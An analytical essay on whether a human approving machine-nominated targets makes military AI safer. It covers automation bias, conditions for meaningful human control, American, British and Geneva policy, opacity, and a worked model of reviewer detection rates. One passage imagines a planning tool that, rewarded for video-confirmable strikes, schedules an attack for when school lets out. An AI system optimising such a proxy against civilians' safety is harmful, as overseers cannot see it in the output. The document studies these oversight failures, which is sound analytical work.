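# Does a human in the loop make military AI safe? What civilian evidence can and cannot show

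## What a human in the loop is, and why it is assumed to make military AI safe

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for possible targets, rank them, match weapons to them and, in some systems, fire. A human in the loop is a person whose approval such a system needs before it can act. When critics ask what happens if the machine is wrong, officials tend to point to that person. In 2021 a U.S. colonel working on defences against small drones told reporters that his forces had no authority "to have a human out of the loop". DiNapoli (2026), a U.S. Army lawyer, quotes him in *The End of the Loop*, along with a CIA official and a British air chief marshal who use the phrase in much the same way.

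U.S. policy does not require a human in the loop, as Michael Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people take the phrase "human in the loop" for a rule because it is so familiar. Whether the person makes the system safer is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on the person's place in the process and what he or she can do from there.

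### From sensor data to strike

A target nomination is a recommendation, by a person or a system, to attack something. According to DiNapoli, planned targeting in U.S. doctrine has six steps. The commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, staff identify the capabilities that suit each target, the commander decides, the force carries out the strike, and analysts assess the result. Unexpected targets go through a faster sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess).

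Software can take over much of the early work in both. Project Convergence 2020, a U.S. demonstration of new military technology, linked three systems. A ground station called TITAN compiled data from various sources, a program called Prometheus recognised threats in that data and generated coordinates, and FIRESTORM paired targets with weapons. A chain like this might display a nomination on a screen that lists a rocket launcher, its coordinates and the artillery battery to use against it.

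An officer is in the loop if they must approve a strike before the battery fires, and on the loop if the battery fires unless they stop it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) shows that the Army's Patriot air-defence system can run either way. In semiautomatic mode, the system ranks threats and the crew engages them by hand. In automatic mode, it fires on whatever meets the set parameters, but the crew can halt it. An officer who does nothing because they are distracted or overloaded holds up the strike when in the loop but lets it through when on the loop.

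People also exercise control much earlier, when they set the limits within which the machine works, such as which kinds of object it may attack and in what area. Automated air defences complete engagements without a person, but only within narrow limits that people set beforehand, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. In the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, Michael Santoro, a management professor, thinks human judgment counts most at this stage. He would use doctrine and rules of engagement to set how much risk to accept, both of missing a threat and of harming civilians, rather than leave that decision to an operator with only seconds to make it.

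These positions are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. In DiNapoli's example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop means driving as a whole, but on the loop if it means only keeping speed and distance. Policy can also change which position a person holds. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that the arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, although its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target.

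An officer who is formally in the loop can also end up on the loop in practice. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the U.S. Army War College, expect overloaded officers to bundle many machine recommendations into one approval. An officer who signs off a package of, say, forty nominations has formally approved every one but may not have looked at any of them.

### Software that recommends and weapons that fire

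A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. Israel's Gospel, for example, recommends targets to human analysts. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons supervised by an operator, or a person "on the loop". If a weapon engages only the targets an operator has selected, the Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous.

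Public debate has mostly been about the weapons, but human approval matters at least as much for decision-support software, where it is all that separates a recommendation from an attack. If the person accepts whatever appears on the screen, the software has in effect chosen the target, even if the weapon is an ordinary one. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who said of the Patriot missile system that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is a fully automated one.

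With weapons that can already fire by themselves, the difficulty is usually lack of time. The Army's C-RAM system shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and its operator has so little time to certify a target that a former operator described the job as nearing the limits of human reaction. Decision-support systems may be developing the same problem. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move too fast for the people who have to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

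### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues find it among the Patriot crews of the 2003 Iraq war, whose doctrine and rote drills had taught them to trust the system without question. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the person acts on the system's wrong recommendation, as when a Patriot operator in that war confirmed an attack on a target the system had misidentified. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, targeting software that normally flags nearby hospitals might miss one because its map is out of date, and an officer who sees no flag might not check further.

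Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a person rejects a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgment. Kahn (2025) explains in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, the flight computer of an F/A-18 fighter sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than even an elite pilot can, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. A pilot who took the stick anyway, trusting his own skill over the computer, would be showing algorithm aversion. The Navy's manual tells pilots to stay out of the loop and watch the launch closely. This is a fair example of calibrated reliance, which means trusting a system as much as its accuracy in the task warrants.

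An officer whose reliance on a system is well calibrated can still fail to catch its errors. If the system is right 99 times in 100 and the officer has only its output to go on, the sensible policy may well be to approve every nomination, including the one that is wrong.

### What counts as safer, and what else a person is for

A safer arrangement is one that leads to fewer attacks on civilians, friendly forces and the wrong objects, and to less accidental escalation, such as a shot at a neutral country's aircraft. The fair comparison is with the same machine, under the same limits, acting without human approval. Wrongful refusals also matter. An officer who refused every proposed target would never hit a civilian but would make the system useless, and a launcher that the officer wrongly spared may go on to kill people on the officer's own side.

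Safety is only one reason for wanting a person in the loop. DiNapoli reproduces a list of nine reasons that the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price drew up. Some bear on safety, such as correcting errors, acting as a fallback in an emergency and slowing the process down. Others have little to do with safety, such as giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, giving a court someone to hold liable and preserving a job.

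Some of these reasons would hold even if human review did not make military AI safer. Kathleen Lawand, then head of the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross, said in 2018 that decisions to kill must remain with humans, because humans apply the law and have to obey it. Her position is about who may decide, so evidence that reviewers miss most errors, or that a machine alone makes fewer, would not refute it.

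Official reassurances often conflate the two. "There is always a human responsible for the use of force", said Kathleen Hicks, then U.S. deputy secretary of defense, in 2023 remarks that Hill and Gerras quote. Her statement is about who is accountable for a strike, and it could be true even if half of all strikes hit the wrong building. People can even be held responsible for things they did not control. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame the operator of a human-machine system, and DiNapoli uses it to argue that such blame can hide design faults. Accountability also may not require a person at the last step. Santoro proposes holding people accountable at earlier steps too, such as an engineer who cut corners or a procurement officer who skipped checks, by extending the distinctions military justice already draws between mistake, negligence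 and intent.

### The argument in premises

Laid out step by step, the assumption that approval makes military AI safe looks like this:

1. The machine sometimes nominates the wrong target.
2. A person reviews each nomination before anyone attacks.
3. The person can recognise the wrong ones.
4. Having recognised a wrong one, the person will reject it.
5. So wrong nominations do not lead to attacks.

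The presence of a person guarantees little of this. Machines err whether or not anyone is watching, and an approval step guarantees only that somebody pressed the button, which is a minimal form of review. DiNapoli objects that the concept of a human in the loop sets no threshold of quality. It covers someone who understands the inputs and can shape the result, but also someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on.

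Recognising an error takes time, training and usually some information that the machine did not have. Santoro considers a case in which intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and a white van appears. He disputes the usual view that a soldier can read the context (how the van moves, what is normal on that street) in a way no model can. He argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into the model, and if they are not, the soldier is working from intuition under stress. He adds that a situation too novel for the model is probably too novel for one overloaded operator as well.

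This argument is strong when the operator sees only what the machine sees, but weaker when the operator has a separate source, such as a radio call from a patrol that has just searched the van. It also depends heavily on the qualifier "in principle", since the system in the field may lack a cue that its designers could have included.

An officer who recognises a bad nomination still has to reject it. Officers may doubt a nomination and approve it anyway because the queue is long or because nobody has given them the authority to hold up a strike. Hill and Gerras expect the pace of high-intensity war to push people towards this sort of deference. An arrangement that avoids these failures is usually called meaningful human control, in which the person has the time, information, understanding and authority to change the outcome, not just a formal power to approve.

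The five lines also leave out two conditions. The person must not do much harm by rejecting correct advice, and the promise of a human check must not lead anyone to accept a worse machine. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) draws the second concern from a study of government algorithms by Ben Green, who argued that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape blame for the harm. Similarly, a commander might field a less accurate targeting program on the grounds that an officer will look at the results.

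Hill and Gerras criticize a broader form of the same reasoning, which they call "humans with AI". The argument is that people and machines can each do things the other cannot, so together they have more capabilities than either alone and will therefore perform better. Hill and Gerras grant the premises for the sake of argument but deny that the conclusion follows, because the setting also matters, and a capability that nobody has time to use adds nothing to the result.

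### Dickerson's attack and the careful defence

In March 2026 Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the U.S. Digital Service, argued in an opinion piece for Military Times against the assumption that a human in the loop makes military AI safe. He called a human "whose sole function is to approve a machine's actions" a design failure. He argued that nobody can concentrate on a job that consists mostly of doing nothing, and that skills decay without use until the operator could not supervise the system properly even when paying attention. He described the result as "confidence without control", which he considers worse than no oversight at all. His evidence is civilian. He relies mainly on the case of the Therac-25 radiation machine and cites recent outages at Amazon as an early warning.

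Dickerson makes two claims, and the second is stronger. The first is that a job consisting only of approval wears down the attention and skill of the person doing it, which would directly affect whether the reviewer recognises errors. The second is that such a job is worse than nothing. Even a bored reviewer may stop an occasional mistake, so the reviewer's presence would have to do enough damage to outweigh those catches. It might, for instance, persuade commanders to drop other safeguards or to trust a machine they would otherwise have restricted tightly. That is possible, and Green has the same worry, but Dickerson does not compare the same system with and without an approver.

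The best reply comes from Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who concedes much of this. She agrees that a human in the loop "engenders a false sense of security" and that putting someone in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk. But she argues that armed forces can control their users to a degree that few civilian employers can, through testing, doctrine and rigorous training, and that they often have decades of experience with highly automated systems under pressure. She thinks they could surpass the commercial sector in managing the risks of AI. In earlier work, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita likewise argued that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents, but that properly calibrated technical and human fail-safes offer the best chance of reducing them.

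So Dickerson and Kahn disagree less than their titles and tone suggest. Dickerson objects to a human whose only role is to approve. Kahn defends trained people working inside a system designed to allow for their weaknesses. They mainly disagree about how often armed forces achieve what Kahn describes, and how many errors it stops when they do. Kahn's defence could also become untestable if "suitable training and procedures" just means whichever ones turn out to work, because then no accident could be evidence against it.

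The claim to test must therefore state its conditions beforehand. It is that trained people with the time, information and authority to refuse will stop enough of a machine's errors to reduce wrong attacks, compared with the same machine acting alone. This could be false. If crews who meet those conditions still approve most of the wrong targets a machine nominates, better training of the same kind will not fix the approval step, and safety will have to come from the machine and the limits people set on it in advance.

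## Checking whether the person has real control

An assessor can check whether the person in a real unit has time, information and authority well before any strike goes wrong. It takes longer to check whether the person understands the system, stays in practice, and has any say in how others configure it. Authority comes first, because better information and more time do not help an officer who is not allowed to refuse.

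### Six conditions and how to check them

An officer has authority to refuse if a refusal stops the strike without penalty to the officer. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, asks that a reviewer have "genuine permission and practical power" to act on an independent judgment in the time available. Crick, who advises the British government on science, was writing in a personal capacity about civilian decisions, but the requirement also applies to a targeting cell. A reject button on the screen doesn't show that an officer has this authority. Approving may take one click while rejecting takes a written justification and a call to a colonel, or a rejected nomination may go to other officers until one accepts it. The assessor should ask for the record of refusals, and for what happened afterwards to the target and to the officer's next appraisal. A log with no refusals could mean that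 the machine was right every time or that officers had learned not to bother refusing. Only an exercise with some deliberately wrong nominations would distinguish between these explanations.

Time is easier to measure. Software can record when a nomination appeared, which images the officer opened and when the officer decided. If approvals come faster than anyone could open the images, nobody is reviewing them, whatever the written procedure. Averages can hide rushed approvals. An officer might have five minutes per nomination over a quiet week but eight seconds during the hour when most of the strikes took place, so the busiest hour is the one to check. An officer who runs over still has the time they need if the nomination waits, but not if it passes to a quicker colleague. The number of errors a short review lets through has to be calculated separately, because it also depends on how often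 the machine errs.

The officer then needs information that does not come from the system under review. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued, in a passage that Crick discusses, that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Without such information, an officer may still have a map, a cropped image and a confidence score, which agree because the same software produced them. The assessor can trace each item to the sensor or person it came from, and then ask what information the officer would still have if the system were switched off.

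Sources that look separate can have a common origin. The intelligence file an analyst consults might be one of the files engineers used to train the model. In a large network, a second source that was independent of the system one day may be part of it a few days later, and an officer who relies on that source would then be checking the system against itself. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes networks of sensors and weapons in which circumstances determine which device spots a candidate target, which one validates it and which one attacks it.

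To understand the system, the officer needs to know what it looks for and when it tends to be wrong, for example that it mistakes irrigation pipes for rocket tubes when the sun is low. The officer does not need to know how a neural network arrives at its answers. An officer who doesn't understand the system can usually quote only an overall accuracy figure from the briefing. One way to test understanding is to show the officer thirty cases before the system processes them and ask which ones it will get wrong. If the officer does no better than chance, a training certificate is not evidence that the officer understands the system.

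Skill is different from understanding, and it fades without use, as Dickerson warned. An analyst who only approves the software's output may know that it is weak at dusk but be unable to judge the image themselves, because they last identified a vehicle from raw imagery two years ago. Comparing the analyst's score today, with the system switched off, with their score at qualification shows whether their skill has faded. The duty roster also helps, because it shows how many hours the analyst worked unaided in the past month.

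Before any nomination reaches the officer, somebody has decided which classes of object the software looks for and the minimum confidence score for nominating one. Suppose a headquarters wants more targets and lowers that threshold from 90 to 70 per cent. The reviewing officers get a longer queue with more mistakes in it, and they may never learn why. An assessor should ask who made each change to the settings, whether the reviewers were told, and whether a run of rejections has ever led anyone to raise the threshold again. The approving officer need not set the threshold, but if the people who set it never hear from the people who see the errors, the approval step can at best catch individual errors without correcting the settings that cause them.

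An officer who lacks authority, time or independent information cannot reliably stop a wrong strike, however able they are. Understanding, skill and influence come in degrees, and a unit that is weak in one of them may still catch a fair number of mistakes. Meeting all six conditions puts a unit's officers in a position to catch errors, but finding out how often they do so requires measurement.

### Meaningful human control as a theory

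Article 36, a British disarmament group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government was already promising that weapons would always remain under human control, and the group wanted to know what that control would consist of. The phrase spread quickly, probably because it was vague enough for states that otherwise disagreed to use it. That vagueness also made it hard to test whether a given system complied.

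The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define "meaningful human control" in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their conduct when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this theory to systems of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions.

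They called one condition tracking, which requires the arrangement as a whole to respond to the relevant people's reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander wants to spare schools, the presence of a school should change what the system does. The other condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

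Suppose an officer approves a list of forty nominations in under a minute, and one entry is a baker's van. The officer has every reason not to attack the van, but would have approved the entry just as fast if it had been a rocket launcher. Those reasons therefore make no difference to the outcome, and the officer adds nothing to tracking. Real reviews can be slower than this and still short. In 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant.

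The arrangement could still satisfy the tracking condition without the officer. If the commander had told the engineers to exclude vehicles parked outside shops, the software might have struck the van from the list. The outcome would then respond to human reasons, though not to those of the person who pressed the button. On this theory, an approval step is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for control.

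Tracing also looks doubtful in this case. The officer expects to take the blame but does not know where the software fails. The engineers know where it fails but not which street it is being used on. The commander knows the street but may never have read the test results. Together they have the knowledge that tracing requires, but no one person has all of it unless the commander has studied how the system performs in that kind of place.

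The theory is better for diagnosis than for measurement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no figure for how responsive a system must be, so two assessors could both read them correctly and still disagree about whether a program that respects a commander's reasons 95 times in 100 is responsive enough. Tracing requires only one suitable person, so an armed force could satisfy it on paper by having a general sign the test report. The six conditions are cruder, but an assessor can check most of them from logs and timings.

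### What American and British policy asks for

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not specify who, if anyone, must approve each attack. A commander who authorizes a defensive gun to fire at any incoming rocket over a certain base for the next six hours may already have exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

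The 2023 version does fairly well on two of the six conditions, understanding and training, because it calls for trained operators and controls they can readily understand. It also has senior officials review some weapons before development and again before fielding, which gives them a way to influence the early choices. It sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require a second source of information. Because it governs weapons, it mostly doesn't cover software that only recommends targets for people to strike with ordinary munitions. The definitions remain in dispute. In July 2026 Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, was still urging the Pentagon to update its definition of an autonomous weapon.

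British policy is similarly flexible. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepted that this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits people set on the system beforehand. Under the second option, no person has to select the individual target. That may be defensible for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, where there is little else to hit. It is much harder to defend in a town, where a limit such as "armoured vehicles in this district" requires the machine to distinguish an armoured vehicle from a bulldozer, and no officer checks the result before the weapon fires. Whether Britain can safely relax human selection of targets therefore depends a great deal on how narrow the limits are and who has tested the machine within them.

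In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights took a stricter position on civilian uses. According to Crick, it found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee was writing about automated decisions on matters such as people's rights and services, and British ministers do not have to apply its test to military targeting. But a government that accepted the test for benefits claims would need to explain why it accepted a weaker one for air strikes.

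### The text that states adopted in Geneva

The widest attempt to agree on rules has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. On 4 September 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a "set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The elements are not binding, but they show how much human control the major military powers would endorse.

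EJIL: Talk! reports that the group first agreed on a definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript of that session, he also said that when the people planning an attack pick out a specific group, such as a particular formation, that differs from giving the system a class of objects and letting it choose within the class. A system that chooses within a class still meets the definition.

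On the chair's reading, the definition would probably cover a missile battery with an automatic mode, even while its crew fires by hand. A program that recommends targets to an officer, who then sends a crewed aircraft, probably would not be covered, because no attack follows until a person acts. Sari thinks the wording is loose enough that it might still cover parts of a network because they could feed a weapon that does qualify. If he is wrong, the Geneva text offers little guidance on the approval of machine-made target lists, which depends heavily on the approving officer.

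States affirmed that compliance with the law of armed conflict requires "control and human judgment". Delegates used that phrase to describe the result a week later, in another machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In this phrase "human" applies only to "judgment", although Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states on the last day of the talks to attach it to both "judgment" and "control". The word "meaningful" is also absent, and campaigners had already held a side event that week on what they called the retreat from it.

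Delegations also disagreed about what the agreed text meant. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". This bears on a question that In den Bosch put to states in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, about whether a person must oversee the moment of selection and attack or can exercise control earlier, before the system picks a target. Türkiye put on the United Nations record its view that the references to control and judgment create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Panama complained in September that the final text lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control, and Mexico regretted that it did not define them more clearly.

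The experts addressed automation bias as one item in a list of precautions. Their December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), asked states to "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This wording only obliges states to try, so an armed force could comply by giving an hour-long lecture, without checking whether officers rejected more wrong targets afterwards. After the adoption, Mexico still wanted firmer provisions on preventing bias.

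States then removed several references that bear directly on the six conditions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists them, and names Russia and the United States among those who insisted on changes. States cut references to design and development, the stage at which people choose target classes and thresholds. They also cut references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), had tied to the ban on indiscriminate attacks in August. Some of the idea survived, since In den Bosch told states that the precautions rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. An assessor could build a decent test of understanding on that requirement. At least as the chair and the delegations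 described it, the text gives no comparable basis for testing time, independent information or freedom to refuse.

### Why states disagree about binding rules

The United Nations transcript of the September meeting of the treaty's parties gives a fair picture of the reasons on each side. Austria wanted legal clarity and feared that many different national interpretations would weaken the law. New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would last, set common standards and strengthen compliance. Mexico argued that technology is moving quickly and that another round of talks about the same questions would leave the law further behind.

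Russia replied that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons with AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It claimed such weapons could reduce harm in war and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. India warned against stigmatising new technology or hindering legitimate research, and pointed out that states face different security situations. The United States asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply, and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. Probably the best practical objection came from Singapore, which would like binding rules eventually but thinks a treaty without the states that build these weapons would hardly be effective.

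Russia is right that existing law applies, but that law, while it forbids attacks on civilians, does not specify how long an officer must examine a nomination or how many sources the officer must consult. If each state chooses its own forms of control, each also judges whether its control is adequate. Supporters of a treaty would need to add detail too, because making the September elements binding would leave the six conditions nearly as open to interpretation as they are now. The 2008 cluster munitions ban partly answers Singapore's objection. States negotiated it outside the CCW when they could not reach consensus there, and it bound its members but not the powers that stayed out.

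At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, and under the consensus rule one objection is enough to block a proposal. The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force. The parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak, citing Swiss radio. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insisted that the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open", Anews reported. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had asked for negotiations a month earlier.

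Britain's position at the conference is less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. The same article also reports that European states expressed support for a new protocol, or openness to one, and France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. The British delegate asked in September for a way forward that could "command broad support", which commits Britain to very little.

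### Whether anyone can oversee an opaque system

All six conditions assume that a person can check a machine without seeing inside it. The neuroscientist Uri Maoz disputed this in 2026, arguing that overseers cannot control systems whose reasoning is opaque to them, so a human in the loop gives only the appearance of control. His premise that the reasoning is opaque is sound enough for much current AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard the same complaint about civilian systems, that nobody can see why they produced a given result.

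People often check the output of a source without understanding how it works. A soldier who works with a mine-detection dog doesn't know what the dog smells or how its brain turns a smell into a signal. When the dog sits down, the soldier probes the ground to find out whether there is a mine. An officer can treat a target nomination in the same way. If the software reports a rocket launcher in an orchard, and a patrol with a view of the orchard confirms it, the officer has verified the output without needing to understand the model's reasoning.

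This reply refutes the general claim that nobody can control an opaque system. It also suggests that the four properties that states cut in September are not equally important. A reviewer with a good second source can manage without an explanation from the machine, but still needs the machine to be reliable and predictable, because a patrol cannot visit every orchard and the officer has to know which nominations most need a visit.

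The reply, however, works only if the officer has something to probe. Suppose the software infers from phone records that a man is a courier for an armed group. The officer can confirm his name and address, and that he is at home, but none of this shows whether he is a courier. The only evidence for that may be a pattern across millions of calls that no analyst could reconstruct. In this case Maoz is right, and the officer must either trust the model or refuse, however carefully they check. The reply also fails when the second source draws on the same data as the first, or when the patrol's answer arrives after the deadline.

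The officer can also miss what the system leaves out. An officer who checks each nominated target against independent evidence may find every wrong entry on the list and still not notice a hospital next door that the software failed to mark. To find such omissions, the officer would have to search the area without relying on the system, which is the work the armed force bought it to avoid.

Opacity does the most damage when the software chooses between options as well as identifying objects. Imagine a planning tool that recommends striking a real launcher at three in the afternoon. The patrol confirms the launcher and the officer approves. Neither knows that the tool selects three o'clock because its engineers rewarded it for strikes that a drone could confirm on video, and the light is best then. School also lets out at that hour, so the street is at its fullest. Every fact on the officer's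 screen is true, and the officer checks it properly. The officer could catch the problem by asking about the time of day, again without any view of the model's reasoning, but would have to think of the question unprompted. Reviewers of a more capable planner have more such questions to think of.

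## Calculating how many machine errors an approval step removes

Even a unit that meets all six conditions will let some wrong nominations through, and three rates are enough to work out how many. The machine's error rate, e, is the share of its nominations that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of those wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects. The false rejection rate, r, is the share of correct nominations that the reviewer rejects. The values of e, d and r in the worked examples below, and the staffing levels, are illustrative and were not measured in a real targeting cell.

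### The share of approvals that are wrong

A fraction e of the nominations is wrong, and the reviewer lets through 1 − d of those, so wrong approvals make up e(1 − d) of everything the machine nominates. The other 1 − e are correct, and the reviewer lets through 1 − r of them, which makes (1 − e)(1 − r). Dividing the wrong approvals by all approvals gives the share of approved nominations that are wrong:

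e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 nominations with e = 0.10, so 100 are wrong and 900 are correct. The table compares an attentive reviewer (d = 0.8, r = 0.1) with one habituated to approving (d = 0.1, r = 0.02).

| Illustrative case | Wrong, approved | Correct, approved | Total approved | Share wrong | Correct, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% | 0 |
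| Attentive reviewer | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% | 90 |
| Habituated reviewer | 90 | 882 | 972 | 9.3% | 18 |

The habituated reviewer is barely better than no review, although the log would show that a person had approved every strike.

Review lowers the share of approvals that are wrong only if d is higher than r. An officer who rejected half of all nominations by tossing a coin would cut the wrong attacks from 100 to 50, but would also reject 450 real targets, so 10 per cent of the approvals would still be wrong.

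In this model, a reviewer can only reject nominations, so review adds wrong attacks only if it leads a commander to accept a less accurate machine. Green had the same worry about government algorithms. With a habituated reviewer, once the machine's error rate rises from 10 per cent to a little over 11, more wrong attacks get through than the original machine would have made unsupervised. The error rate would have to pass 50 per cent for that to happen with the attentive reviewer.

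### Errors that the reviewer shares with the machine

So far, d has been the same for every kind of mistake. Now suppose that 50 of the machine's 100 mistakes come from an out-of-date database that the attentive reviewer also relies on, and that the reviewer catches none of those. The reviewer still catches 40 of the other 50, so 60 of 870 approvals are wrong (6.9 per cent). The reviewer is as careful as before, but their overall detection rate has halved to 0.4. More time with the same database could remove at most the 10 remaining mistakes that didn't come from it.

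Something like this happened before American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. The paper's later article, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), cites officials who said the site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it went into the Maven Smart System, the software the Pentagon uses to combine intelligence and manage targets. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information.

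Reviewers can sometimes catch a shared error. Satellite images of Minab from 2018 showed play markings on the ground. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) recounts a CNN report that the target-development platform carried alerts about old records, which commanders set aside to move quickly. A reviewer who had looked at recent imagery, or stopped at the alert, would have had a reason to doubt the record.

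Adding a second reviewer works well if the two make their mistakes independently. Suppose that each strike needs two approvals and both reviewers have the attentive rates. The second catches 16 of the 20 errors that the first let through, leaving 4. But if both rely on the faulty database, the second catches only 8 of the 60 errors that the first let through, and the share of wrong approvals falls only from 6.9 to 6.7 per cent. The second reviewer still refuses another 81 real targets.

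The second reviewer may catch fewer errors if she can see the first one's decision. If she takes a colleague's approval as a sign that the target is sound, her rates may fall to the habituated level, and she would then catch 2 of the 20 errors instead of 16. The first reviewer may also be less careful, knowing that someone else will look. If relying on each other lowered both detection rates to 0.5, 25 wrong nominations would get through, compared with 20 for one attentive reviewer working alone.

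Reviewers who work separately may still make the same mistakes if they have learned to expect the same thing. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which is about people labelling blood cell images, warns that labellers who all see few positive cases can make correlated mistakes that extra labels do not cancel.

### How much time each nomination gets

Five reviewers working eight hours without a break have 144,000 seconds between them, or 144 seconds for each of 1,000 nominations and 14.4 seconds for each of 10,000. An officer with 144 seconds might compare the image with last week's and ask a patrol what it can see, while 14.4 seconds is probably enough to read the label and glance at the picture. Requiring two people to approve each strike halves both figures unless the unit doubles its staff.

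Software can speed up the nomination of targets without speeding up their review. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, officials told the Los Angeles Times. If lists get longer and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have less time for each target.

How far d falls when there is less time depends on the task, and extra checking usually brings diminishing returns. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that had to find one wrong figure in a financial draft. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, and even a ninth check may not show a targeting officer whether the machine is wrong.

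Suppose the five reviewers fall to the habituated rates when they have 14.4 seconds per nomination. Of 10,000 nominations with e = 0.10, they would approve 9,720, of which 900 would be wrong. They could instead spend the whole day on the 1,000 nominations that look most doubtful. If those contained 300 of the errors, attentive review would catch 240 errors, compared with 100 when the reviewers spread their time evenly. But the other 9,000 nominations would go ahead unread, and 760 wrong attacks would remain. To reduce that number to 20, the unit would have to review an ordinary batch of 1,000 and hold the rest, giving up most of the speed it bought the software for.

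High volume doesn't always explain short reviews, however. The Lieber Institute at West Point cites reports that Lavender, the Israeli program, produced at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks of the Gaza war. At the reported 20 seconds each, one analyst could have approved all of them by working about five hours a day. Five analysts working eight hours a day could have given each one about 163 seconds, roughly eight times as long. Recommendations don't arrive evenly, though, and even 163 seconds may be far too short to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group.

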